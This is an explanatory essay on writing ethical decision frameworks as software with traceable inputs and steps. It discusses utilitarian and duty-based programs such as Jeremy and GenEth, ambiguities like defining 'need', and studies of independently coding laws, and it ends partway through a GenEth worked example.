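# Writing ethical decision frameworks as software with visible inputs, steps and outputs

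## What does it mean to write an ethical decision framework as software?

An ethical decision framework is a set of considerations and a rule for using them to judge what to do. Hospital committees, companies and teachers use such frameworks, usually as a printed list of questions to talk through. Writing one as software means turning the considerations into data and the rule into instructions that a computer can carry out. Machine ethics, the field that attempts this, studies how to build moral considerations into machines' decisions. Its motive is partly philosophical. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson point out that a theory has to be made precise before anyone can program it, and they expect the effort to improve the theory as well as the machine.

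### Guiding a judgement and computing one

Most printed frameworks serve a different purpose. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University publishes one with six "lenses", among them rights, justice and the common good. The user gathers facts, identifies the people affected, looks at the case through each lens and then decides. The Center says its framework is "not an ethics algorithm; there is no such thing", because the analysis changes with the number and kind of people affected, their relationships, the wider context, the benefits and harms at stake and the weight given to each lens. It adds that the process is not linear, since the user may notice an overlooked person while applying a lens and have to return to the facts.

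Most of this is too weak to support the conclusion. A program can take the number of people affected as data, and it can go back and repeat a step. But the framework has no rule for cases where the lenses conflict, because the Center leaves that balancing to the user. Two careful people could start from the same facts, follow the framework correctly and reach opposite decisions. Somebody would have to supply the missing rule before a program could run, and that would mean making a moral choice that the Center deliberately left open.

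In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the Dartmouth philosopher James Moor responds to the claim that ethics has no algorithm. He grants for the sake of argument that no algorithm settles every case, but replies that people still manage to act ethically, so a robot could be given an equivalent of whatever procedure they use. Computers often find acceptable answers to problems even when nobody has an algorithm for finding the best one. Moor's reply is fair as a point about competence, but it offers less to anyone who wants to check the decision. People often cannot say how they arrived at a moral judgement, and a machine that copied their procedure might be just as hard to follow.

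### The parts of the program

To check a program's decision, a person can examine its inputs, intermediate values and output. An input is anything that someone must give the program, such as the options, the facts, the affected parties, ratings or probabilities. An intermediate value is a result that the program computes along the way and that has a stated moral meaning, such as a score for how far an option respects a patient's autonomy. Most of what a program computes, such as a loop counter, has no such meaning and so does not count as an intermediate value. The output is what the program returns, which may be a verdict, a ranking, a score, a list of reasons or a refusal to decide.

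A trace is the record of the inputs, rules and intermediate values that produced one output. It is faithful if it reports the steps that produced the output, rather than a justification composed by a separate process. Because people disagree about the right answers to ethical questions, Moor thinks the best way to test an ethical machine is to ask it for justifications and see whether they are as persuasive as those of a good human decision-maker. A program with a separate routine for writing plausible reasons could pass that test even if those reasons played no part in its decisions.

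A specification states the framework exactly enough that two programmers working from it would build programs that give the same outputs. Verification is checking that a program satisfies its specification. Validation is checking that the specification captures what people morally intended, and it can fail even when the program passes verification.

### Which machines have moral steps to inspect

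Many machines help or harm people without containing any of these parts. Moor's classification, first published in 2006, divides ethical agents into four kinds.

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples are a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of children as riders.
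- An implicit ethical agent has a design that reflects ethical considerations, typically safety or security. A cash machine must pay out the right amount, and often limits what a customer can withdraw in a day. Cockpit alarms that warn of the ground or of another aircraft belong here too.
- An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about a variety of situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict.
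- A full ethical agent does this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). Normal adult humans are the standard case.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how each of these machines reached a decision. The cash machine's log holds a balance, a limit and a sum paid. Honesty explains why the bank's engineers wrote the code as they did, but it appears nowhere in the log. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), likewise notes that the programmers made the transactions accurate but did not encode the need to be honest. There is even less to find in the robot camel jockeys, since their moral benefit is that they replaced child riders. In both cases people did the moral reasoning beforehand, and the machine holds no record of it. An explicit agent contains the moral principle itself, as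 code that takes values in and passes values on, so it is the only kind of machine in which an outsider can find moral steps to inspect. Human beings also reason morally, but they offer testimony about their reasons rather than a record of them.

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes differ only in degree. The classification has still lasted, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value to regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

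### Where the principle comes from

A designer might draw on three main families of moral theory. Consequentialists judge an action by its consequences; the best-known of them, the utilitarians, hold that the right action produces the greatest net well-being for everyone. Deontologists judge an action by whether it follows the moral rules or duties that apply, such as a parent's obligations to their child. Virtue ethicists ask what a person with virtues such as courage, justice and temperance would do. Zhong and colleagues also mention particularists, who treat every theory as a rule of thumb and judge case by case.

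Some of these theories are easier to program than others. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, consider only theories that supply one or more principles for choosing an action, arguing that other approaches do not clearly specify the correct action in a dilemma. Arithmetic over consequences and a list of duties both have an obvious form as code, but a program based on virtue ethics first needs a model of the virtuous person. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless list several systems whose designers have tried to build on virtues.

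Designers also differ in how they build a principle into a machine. Allen, Smit and Wallach gave the usual terms in *Artificial morality* (2005): top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summary of *Moral Machines*, a later book by Wallach and Allen, top-down designers program an ethical theory directly into the machine, bottom-up designers rely on machine learning or artificial evolution, and hybrid designers combine the two. Bottom-up systems typically learn from examples, such as experts' judgements or answers that researchers collect from the public.

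The choice between writing the rules and having a system learn them affects what a trace can contain. A top-down designer has to name each quantity in order to write the rule, so each intermediate value has a stated moral meaning. A system that learns from thousands of judgements may agree with people just as often and still contain no number that anyone could label "harm to the patient". In a hybrid design, the designer can fix the moral categories and have the system learn only the rule for combining them, as the Andersons did in their later systems.

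### Jeremy, a program for adding up pleasure

The Andersons and Armen started with hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that looked easiest to compute. It holds that an action is right when, of all those open to the agent, it is likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. Jeremy Bentham, one of the theory's founders, called this procedure "moral arithmetic", and the program that carries it out, Jeremy, is named after him. It dates from 2005 and is entirely top-down.

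The user describes an action and names a person it affects. For that person the user picks one of five levels of pleasure, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three levels of likelihood. The user repeats this for each person and each action. Jeremy converts the pleasure levels into 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and converts "very likely", "somewhat likely" and "not very likely" into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It then computes, for each action,

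total net pleasure = sum, over all persons affected, of (pleasure × likelihood)

and presents the action with the highest total. If two or more actions tie for the highest, it presents them all, since the theory counts them as equally right.

In an example with invented numbers, a hospital ward can extend its visiting hours or keep the usual ones. The choice affects a patient who wants company, a roommate who wants quiet, and a nurse.

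| Person | Extend the hours | Keep the usual hours |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | very pleasurable, very likely: 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | somewhat displeasurable, very likely: −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 |
| Roommate | somewhat displeasurable, somewhat likely: −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | somewhat pleasurable, somewhat likely: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Nurse | somewhat displeasurable, very likely: −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | somewhat pleasurable, somewhat likely: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
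| Total | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The user's words are the inputs, the products and totals are intermediate values, and the output is to extend the hours. Each intermediate value has a plain meaning. For example, 1.6 is the pleasure the patient can expect from longer visits. The table is a faithful trace because the formula runs on exactly these numbers.

Now suppose the user decides that longer hours are very likely, rather than somewhat likely, to disturb the roommate. The roommate's product under "extend" drops from −0.5 to −0.8, the total for that action drops from 0.3 to 0, and the output switches to keeping the usual hours, which scores 0.2. Nothing else in the table changes, so an outsider who compares the two tables can identify the one entry that reversed the decision and ask the user to defend it.

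Some changes don't alter the recommendation. If we change the nurse's benefit from the usual hours in the original table to "not very likely", that product falls to 0.2 and the total for the usual hours falls to −0.1. Jeremy still recommends extending the hours, but the margin between the two actions grows from 0.1 to 0.4. Anybody who saw only the recommendation would miss this change.

The user doesn't control everything that decides the recommendation. If the designers had set "somewhat likely" to 0.6 instead of 0.5, the same answers would give 0.2 for extending the hours and 0.4 for keeping them, and the recommendation would flip. The conversion figures therefore belong in both the specification and the trace. Even then, a trace of this kind can't show that the user forgot someone, such as the patient across the corridor, because the table only has rows for the people the user entered.

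Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal version of a program like Jeremy would have the advantages of doing the arithmetic strictly, treating everyone impartially and considering all possible actions. Jeremy's formula is impartial, because a person's name has no effect on the product. But the user supplies the list of people, the list of actions and every rating, and can favour a friend in any of them.

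For related reasons, some researchers would deny that Jeremy is an explicit ethical agent. In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) argue that a machine that receives a table of numbers and calculates which action maximises utility is still only an implicit agent. They say explicit agency requires autonomy, meaning that nobody can guarantee the machine will always choose an ethical action. They also object to classifying machines by their internal logic, as Moor does, because the internal logic of artificial agents is too complex and opaque for a regulator to rely on. Their concern is legal liability, where it matters whether a machine made a choice or malfunctioned. For someone who wants to check a decision, predictability is an advantage, and Jeremy's internal logic fits on one line. Still, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues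 are right about where the moral judgement comes from. Jeremy only did arithmetic based on the user's judgement that the roommate would suffer and the designers' judgement that only pleasure counts.

Even a formula this short can be coded incorrectly. Two actions might each affect three people, all of them "somewhat pleased", with likelihoods of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 for the first action and 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 for the second. Both totals are 1.2, so the actions tie. But if a careless programmer had the program add the numbers from left to right in standard binary floating-point arithmetic, it would get 1.2000000000000002 for the first and 1.2 for the second, and would present the first action as the only right one. This is a failure of verification, because the program does not produce the tie that the specification requires.

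The Andersons and Armen gave up hedonistic act utilitarianism because, in their view, it fails validation against the intuitions of expert ethicists. They also require an ethical theory to be consistent, complete and possible to follow in practice, and they think this one is consistent and complete and can be followed in practice. Their example of the failure is killing one person to save five. If each survivor is entered as "very pleasurable, very likely" and each person who dies as "very displeasurable, very likely" (invented entries again), killing the one scores five times 1.6 minus 1.6, or 6.4, and refusing scores −6.4. A five-point scale is crude for such a case, since it cannot rate a death lower than any other very unpleasant experience, but a finer scale would not help as long as the five gains together outweigh the one loss. Anderson and Anderson add that the theory can conflict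 with justice, because what people deserve depends on their past behavior and the theory counts only future consequences. They turned to theories with several duties because a theory that adds everyone's pleasure into one total can justify sacrificing one person for the greater net good.

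## What must be settled before a moral theory can run as a program?

A program can't follow the rule "Treat the patient most in need" until someone defines "need". Suppose a ward has one course of treatment left and two patients who could use it. Patient A's condition rates 9 out of 10 for severity, and without treatment she will lose one year of life. Patient B's condition rates 5, but he will lose ten years. A gets the treatment if "need" means how ill a patient is now, and B gets it if "need" means how many years of life a patient would lose without it.

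Both readings fit the rule's wording, and each takes one line of code. A committee could adopt the rule unanimously and not discover that its members disagreed about its meaning until a case like this came up. A programmer would discover the ambiguity sooner, because the program can't compare two patients without a formula for need.

### Choices that a sentence can leave open

Features other than severity and expected loss might matter. Some people would say that a patient needs a treatment only as far as it would help. If the treatment would give A back her whole year and B only six months, A gains more from it even though B has more to lose. Pain, age, time spent waiting and dependent children might also matter. Leaving a feature out is a moral choice too, since a program with no entry for pain will treat two otherwise identical patients as equals even if one is in agony. In practice, the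 input form often determines which features are included. METHAD, an adviser for clinical ethics cases, can use only the facts that its form has a field for.

Somebody also has to list the options. B's illness may be slow enough that the staff could treat A today and order another course for B next month, which would save all eleven years. A program that only ranks "treat A" against "treat B" cannot select this option. Somebody must also decide who counts. The ward might consider only the patients in its beds, or also the people on its waiting list, or also those who will probably arrive tomorrow. If tomorrow's patients count, the best option may be to keep the last course for one of them.

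Now suppose the programmer decides that severity and expected loss should count equally. One way is to divide each number by the maximum on its scale and add the results. Severity has a maximum of 10, but years of life have no natural maximum. If the programmer sets it at 10 years, A scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 and B scores 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, so the program picks B. If the programmer sets it at 40 years, A scores 0.925 and B scores 0.75, so the program picks A. The choice switches at 22.5 years, where B's nine extra years add as much to the score as A's four extra points of severity. A committee could debate whether the sickest should come first without discussing where to set this maximum.

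Multiplying the two features avoids the problem with the top of the scale, but the result then depends on where the designer puts zero. If zero severity means perfect health, A scores 9 × 1 = 9 and B scores 5 × 10 = 50. A designer might instead put zero at severity 5, reasoning that patients at that level can safely wait. A then scores 4 × 1 = 4 and B scores 0 × 10 = 0, which reverses the recommendation.

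| How the program computes need | Patient A | Patient B | It picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present severity | 9 | 5 | A |
| Expected loss in years | 1 | 10 | B |
| Sum, with 10 years as the top of the scale | 1.0 | 1.5 | B |
| Sum, with 40 years as the top of the scale | 0.925 | 0.75 | A |
| Product, with zero at perfect health | 9 | 50 | B |
| Product, with zero at severity 5 | 4 | 0 | A |

These formulas also rely on assumptions about the severity scale that may not hold. Picking the highest score only requires the ratings to be in the right order. Adding scores requires the step from 8 to 9 to be as large as the step from 4 to 5, and multiplying them also requires a meaningful zero. Nurses who rate patients from 1 to 10 may only be ranking them.

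When the options help different numbers of people, the programmer must decide how to combine amounts. Suppose the supply that would treat A, whose severity is 9, could instead treat two patients with a severity of 5 each, and that only severity counts. A rule that compares individuals picks A, by 9 to 5, while a rule that adds severities picks the pair, by 10 to 9. Moving the zero of the scale up by two points changes A's score to 7 and the pair's to 3 + 3 = 6, so the adding rule picks A as well. With one patient on each side, the shift cancels out, so a programmer who tested the rule only on such cases would not notice that the zero mattered.

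The time horizon can decide the case too. Suppose A will die now without treatment and in a year with it, while B will die in five years without treatment and in fifteen with it. With a five-year horizon, the program records a loss of one year for A and none for B. At six years the losses are equal, and beyond that B's is larger. Discounting matters less here. If the program counts each year at 90% of the one before, B's ten years shrink to about 3.8, still more than A's one.

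The programmer must also decide how to handle missing data and ties. If nobody has estimated B's loss, the program could enter zero, enter an average, ask for the figure or decline to answer. Entering zero treats ignorance about B as evidence that he will be fine. If the programmer makes no decision, the program will still do something, and it may be odd. The programming language Python often represents a missing number as NaN ("not a number"), and any test of whether NaN is greater or smaller than another number comes out false. Python's function for finding the largest item starts with the first item on the list and replaces it only if a later one is greater, so if B's figure is missing, it returns whichever of A and B is listed first. It also returns the first item in a genuine tie, so a ward that lists patients alphabetically would favour Adams over Young. Jeremy, the program for adding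 up pleasure, avoids favouring the first item in a tie by presenting every tied action.

### The value of doing nothing

An independent designer drafting an "ethics calculator" for future AI systems had to decide how to score doing nothing. The calculator adds up the value that each option builds and destroys, including the value of upholding rights, and favours the option with the greatest expected long-term value. At first the designer scored doing nothing at zero and measured every other option against it. Saving someone who would otherwise have died counted as a gain for acting. The death did not also count as a loss for doing nothing, because that would have counted the same life twice.

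For example, suppose a life is worth 100 and saving it requires violating a right worth 150. On the zero baseline, acting scores 100 − 150 = −50 and doing nothing scores 0, so the calculator recommends doing nothing. If the programmer also enters the death as a loss of 100 under doing nothing, that option scores −100 while acting still scores −50, so the calculator recommends acting.

In January 2024 the designer revised the method so that the lists of gains and losses contain no entry that is merely the opposite of another, and doing nothing has its own entries. In the example, the death now appears once, as a loss of 100 under doing nothing, while acting scores −150. Doing nothing still scores 50 points higher, as it did with the zero baseline, but the revised record is easier to check because the old method left the column for doing nothing blank even though someone died under that option.

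The two methods can also give different recommendations. Some people think that losing a life is worse than saving one is good. If the designer set the loss at 200 and left the gain at 100, doing nothing would still score higher than acting under the zero baseline (0 against −50), but acting would score higher under the revised method (−150 against −200). So the choice of baseline, which looks technical, is partly a moral one.

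The designer set the weights by "feel", to match personal intuitions, and expects that changing them much would produce obviously counterintuitive results. That may be true, but the designer had tried only a few scenarios, and fitting one person's intuitions is a weak test. Writing the features down did at least let readers criticize them. A provisional list of what might go into the value of a human life includes earning potential, reproductive potential and "cuteness/attractiveness". A doctor who let a patient's looks influence triage would probably never admit it, which would make the practice harder to criticize.

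The designer also imagines a switch that kills one person if flipped and otherwise gives everyone in the world a pinch. Many people would not want their own pinch weighed against a stranger's life. A program that adds up everyone's pain therefore needs a rule about whether people can exclude their own from the total.

### When several people code the same law

Researchers have tested how well legislation can serve as a software specification by asking several people to code the same text. Legislation is a reasonable test case because its drafters try harder to be precise than most writers on ethics do.

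Speed limits are about as simple as laws get. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers separately wrote programs to enforce speed limits. Robohub identifies the study as *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, by Greg Conti, Woodrow Hartzog, Lisa Shay and John Nelson. The programmers had the speed limits and a car's actual speeds from a commute of about an hour. Some programs issued no tickets for the trip, while at least one issued a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

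The law did not specify whether the programmers should count a run of readings above the limit as one offence or many. If a sensor takes a reading every second, a driver who speeds for half a minute has committed either one offence or thirty. The law also did not specify whether to allow a margin above the limit, as police officers usually do. On hilly roads, the car exceeded the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control to it. The programmers were not lawyers, but legal training alone would probably not have led them to a single answer.

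In *Encoding legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues had three research assistants with legal training translate parts of the Australian Copyright Act 1968 into Turnip, a programming language for legal rules. A Turnip programmer defines "atoms", most of which are statements that can be true or false, and connects them with if–then rules. In the first week, the assistants worked alone on four exceptions that let people use a work without permission for purposes such as research or news reporting. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on key atoms and then worked alone on three other sections. The researchers measured the overlap between two assistants by dividing the number of atoms or rules they shared by the average number the two had written.

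*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a follow-up on mostly the same sections. Eight participants from a university in Dhaka, in two groups of four, learned a fixed procedure for turning sentences into atoms by picking out the subject, predicate, object and qualifiers. They encoded eight sections, three while the researchers monitored them and five independently.

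Both teams measured the overlap twice. Before the second measurement, Witt's team tidied up naming, tense and rule structure, and the later team matched atoms and rules that differed in wording but meant the same.

| Study and condition | Shared atoms, before and after | Shared rules, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Witt and colleagues, working alone | 4.3%, then 39.6% | 0%, then 16.9% |
| Witt and colleagues, after agreeing on atoms | 57.6%, then 84.9% | 1.0%, then 38.7% |
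| *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, working alone | 46.8%, then 58.2% | 18.1%, then 37.5% |
| *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, with monitoring | 88.9%, then over 97% | 86.7%, then over 97% |

The monitored figures are impressive, but the people who monitored the work had also devised the recipe, and two groups provide only one comparison. The effect of the meeting is uncertain as well, because Witt's team had only three coders, who encoded different sections in the two weeks. The independent work in the follow-up is more informative. Two groups with the same training and text shared little more than a third of their rules, even after the researchers matched rules with the same meaning.

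Overlap is also a poor guide to whether two programs would give the same verdicts. One of Witt's coders turned "research or study" into a single atom, while another used eight. A coder can also write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two. Differences like these lower the overlap but may leave every verdict unchanged.

Other differences between the coders' rules could affect a result. An Australian court has considered "research" and "study" separately, so combining them in a single atom may misstate the law. The Act lists matters that someone judging fair dealing "shall" have regard to; two coders wrote these as obligations and the third wrote them as plain statements. Only one of the three printed rules includes how much of the work a person copied, though the other coders may have dealt with that elsewhere.

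Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested verdicts directly in *Code-ifying the Law*. Fifteen teams built tools to advise people on a provision of US bankruptcy law that keeps a bankrupt person liable for debts from fraud, domestic support such as child support, and certain student debts. The person can be released from the student debts if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours, and all finished early.

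Courts agree that each type of debt needs separate consideration. The researchers tested the fifteen tools on imaginary debtors with different combinations of debts, and only two tools handled every case correctly. Only one of those two came from a team with a law student. Several tools stopped asking questions once the user reported child support, so a user who also had student loans would get no advice about them. Some teams believed that people could escape a debt for fraud by becoming students.

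Unlike the separation of debts, "undue hardship" has no settled meaning, and US courts use two standards for it. Six of the nine teams without a law student asked users whether they would suffer undue hardship. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left out the exception and told everyone with student debt that they had to pay.

All six law students recognised that the term was ambiguous. One refused to code it and sent users to a lawyer. The other five made the courts' standards stricter, because strict standards were easier to code. For example, many replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although judges have released people above that line from student debt.

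The computer scientists were much more confident in the results than the law students. Fifteen of the nineteen computer scientists would have let court clerks use their tool to decide cases, while none of the six law students would. The participants were students working for a few hours, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and long timelines. Still, it's worrying that so many of them missed errors in the part of the law that was supposed to be clear.

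### What carries over from law to ethics

The programmers in these studies had to decide what counted as one act, how finely to divide a concept and which exceptions to include. Someone coding a moral rule has to decide the same things, usually with less guidance. Unlike a statute, a rule such as "Treat the patient most in need" has no official text and no courts to settle what it means, so I expect independent programmers to diverge at least as much over it. None of these experiments tested that directly.

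Ethics is easier to program than law in one respect. A hospital's ethics committee can decide what it means by "need" before anyone writes code, and publish that decision with a few worked cases, such as A and B, and their expected answers. Witt and colleagues point out that Australian courts can rule only on actual disputes and can't advise programmers in advance.

The law students in the hardship example replaced a vague standard with a related one that was easy to measure. If a ward already records severity scores, the committee might be similarly tempted to define "need" as severity, and the program would then favour A because severity was convenient to measure.

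Many terms in ethics, such as "undue hardship" and "need," are open-textured, meaning that they have clear central cases but nobody can list in advance everything they cover. Company codes of ethics are full of them. In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi discuss a customer-service code that requires staff to share a customer's information on a "need-to-know" basis and to make all correspondence accurate and easy to understand. They think experts could never write enough detailed rules to cover every situation, so they have a program learn the rules from cases that people have already judged.

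In one example, a sales assistant praises a product as environmentally friendly when this has nothing to do with the customer's enquiry. The program receives five answers that a person has labelled, three as unethical and two as acceptable. It also receives data on whether each answer contains a sensitive slogan and whether it is relevant. From these it derives the rule that an answer is unethical if it contains a sensitive slogan and is not relevant.

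The rule is easy to read, which is an advantage over most machine learning. But a person still had to decide what was "sensitive" and what was "relevant", and both terms are open-textured too. The five cases don't settle the rule either. All three unethical answers were both sensitive and irrelevant, and the two acceptable ones were neither, so a rule that mentioned only sensitivity, or only irrelevance, would have fitted them equally well. An irrelevant remark with no slogan is acceptable under the rule that the program derived, but unethical under a rule about irrelevance alone.

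### Whether moral judgement can be codified at all

Some philosophers see a more basic problem than vague words. John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that no set of rules can capture a good person's moral outlook. However carefully someone wrote the rules, following them mechanically would clearly be wrong in some cases, and a good person could see this without consulting another rule.

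Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, offers an explanation for this. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he holds that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even against it. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you had stolen it from a library. Jeremy's design would make it get some of these cases wrong. For example, it counts a bully's enjoyment of someone's humiliation as a plus, while many people would say that the enjoyment makes the bullying worse.

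Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied the objection to machines, particularly autonomous weapons, in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argue that if moral judgement can't be codified, it requires more than following rules, such as moral imagination or the ability to perceive a fact as morally important, and that robots can't have these abilities. They add that even a robot that made the same decisions as a good person would not make them for the right reasons. This second argument may matter a great deal for deciding whether to deploy such a weapon, but it matters less for checking a decision, because an outsider can examine a program's inputs and steps whether or not the program has reasons of its own.

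Generalists, who believe that there are true moral principles, reply that Dancy's examples only show how carelessly people state principles. "Return what you borrow to its rightful owner" gives the right answer about the stolen book, and a program could follow it if someone entered the owner's name. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith add that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which they could hardly do if the actions we call right had no pattern in common.

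I find this persuasive as an argument that a pattern exists. But people can learn a pattern that nobody can write down at a usable length. A system that learns from examples might learn it too and still contain no principle that anyone could read. So generalism could be true, and machines could make good moral decisions, even if nobody could write a program that makes those decisions in visible steps.

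Another reply is to make the rules defeasible, so that each one holds unless an exception applies. Dyoub and colleagues note that people commonly describe ethical rules this way, and logicians have exact methods for computing with defeasible rules. One of Witt's coders used such a method to encode a section on renting out copyright works, writing a general rule, an exception for computer programs and a line that gave the exception priority. A hospital's program could likewise include a rule to treat the sicker patient unless that patient has refused treatment. Dancy could accept some of this, since he allows that certain features count by default.

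Defeasible rules deal well with exceptions that somebody has anticipated. If the programmer forgot to include an exception for refusal, the program will recommend treating A against her will. An instruction such as "unless something more important applies" won't help, because the program has no way to determine when something does. McDowell's good person is supposed to notice these cases. Defeasible rules do make the mistake easy to correct, because the programmer can see from the record that the severity rule applied and nothing overrode it, then add the missing exception without rewriting the rest.

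A more modest reply is to restrict the program to a narrow domain, where cases resemble one another and only a few features matter, instead of codifying morality as a whole. The speed-limit experiment suggests that even a narrow domain requires judgement. Few domains are narrower, yet the programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every reading above the limit. But most of that disagreement would disappear if someone decided what counts as a single offence and how large a margin to allow. I think this is the best of the three replies because a committee could settle such questions in a meeting, which it couldn't do for morality in general.

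Someone still has to decide which cases belong in the domain. A program for choosing between two patients will accept the figures for patients A and B even if B is the only surgeon on duty and a dozen injured people are on their way. The person entering the figures has to notice this, and the program can't check whether they did.

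## How can a program weigh duties that conflict?

Duties can conflict even in a narrow domain. A nurse whose patient refuses a useful drug has a duty to help him and a duty to respect his choice, and she can't fully satisfy both. A program for such cases needs a list of duties and a rule for deciding between them, but the two best-known lists don't include such a rule.

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross listed seven duties: to keep promises, to make up for wrongs, to return favours, to distribute goods justly, to help others, to improve oneself and not to harm anyone. Ross called each of these a prima facie duty, meaning that it holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. Someone who has promised to meet a friend and comes across a serious accident should stop and help, but the promise still has weight, so they owe the friend an apology.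 Ross thought that the duty not to harm was generally stricter than the duty to help. He gave no ranking beyond a few remarks of this kind and left the verdict in each case to judgement.

Most medical ethicists use the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), an approach known as principlism. The principles are beneficence (promote the patient's welfare), non-maleficence (do no harm), respect for the patient's autonomy, and justice (distribute care fairly). *Implications of Large Language Models for Clinical Practice* describes the four as prima facie obligations of equal importance. A programmer would still need a rule for how large a gain in welfare justifies a given loss of autonomy.

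Both lists do at least name quantities that a programmer can score.

### Learning the rule from judged cases

Anderson, Anderson and Armen, who had built Jeremy to add up pleasure, then built MedEthEx (2006) to learn the missing rule for weighing duties from cases that ethicists had already judged. It covered one dilemma, in which a competent patient refuses a treatment that would help and the staff must either accept the refusal or challenge it. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) call MedEthEx the only earlier attempt they know of to build an algorithmic adviser for clinical ethics, and say it stayed an early prototype.

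The simplest rule such a program could learn is a set of fixed weights. The program would multiply each duty's score by its weight, add the results and choose the action with the highest total. Anderson and Anderson (2014) report in *GenEth* that they had earlier proved that fixed weights can't capture every relationship between duties.

An invented example shows how fixed weights can fail. Suppose ethicists approve of encouraging a reluctant patient to take a walk, which lowers his autonomy by one point and raises his benefit by one. They object to forcing surgery on him, which lowers autonomy by two points and raises benefit by four. If autonomy has weight *a* and benefit has weight *b*, the first judgement requires *b* to be greater than *a*. The second requires 4*b* to be less than 2*a*, which means *b* is less than half of *a*. No positive weights meet both conditions. But a rule with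 two alternatives fits both judgements: choose an action if it is better on benefit by at least 1 and worse on autonomy by no more than 1, or if it is better on autonomy by at least 2.

GenEth, the successor to MedEthEx, learns rules of this form in any domain for which an ethicist supplies cases. The ethicist scores each action on every duty, using a positive whole number if the action satisfies the duty and a negative whole number if the action violates it. The program stores each action as a tuple, an ordered list with one number per duty. It represents a case by subtracting the worse action's tuple from the better action's tuple.

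A principle in GenEth consists of one or more clauses, and each clause sets a lower bound on the difference between two actions for each duty. One action counts as preferable to the other if the differences meet all the bounds in at least one clause.

### When should a car take over from its driver?

Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with a car that can take control from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. The car's five duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep within the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people.

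In their second case, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0), in the order just given, and leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The ethicist prefers taking control, so the case is represented by the first tuple minus the second. The result is (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), meaning that taking control is two points better for staying in lane and two points worse for autonomy.

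| Case | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of the lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
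| 5. Driver goes far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and hasn't braked | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

GenEth makes two examples from each case. The principle must accept the case itself and reject the same case with every sign reversed. The program starts with one clause whose bounds are so low that it accepts everything, then raises the bounds until the clause rejects all the reversed cases. If the clause then also rejects an original case, the program adds another clause to cover it.

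1. With only case 1 entered, the program must reject a difference of −2 on autonomy. It raises the bound for autonomy to −1 and leaves the others alone.
2. The reverse of case 2 is (0, −2, 2, 0, 0), which passes that clause. The program therefore adds a bound of −1 on staying in lane. The clause still rejects case 2 itself, since autonomy is −2, so the program adds a second clause that accepts any action at least one point better on staying in lane.
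3. Case 3 passes the first clause and its reverse fails both, so nothing changes.
4. The reverse of case 4 is (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), which passes the first clause. The program adds a bound of −3 on harm to exclude it. It also needs a third clause to accept case 4 itself.

After four cases, one action is preferable to another if at least one of these clauses holds:

- it is better on staying in lane by at least 1;
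- it is worse on staying in lane by no more than 1, worse on autonomy by no more than 1 and worse on preventing harm by no more than 3;
- it is better on preventing collisions by at least 1.

The program hasn't yet learned from case 5, (0, 0, −2, 4, 0), in which the ethicists preferred taking control. No clause supports that choice. The first fails because the difference on staying in lane is 0, the second because the difference on autonomy is −2, and the third because the difference on collisions is 0. The reverse, (0, 0, 2, −4, 0), satisfies the second clause, which has no bound on speed, so the program would leave the speeding driver in control.

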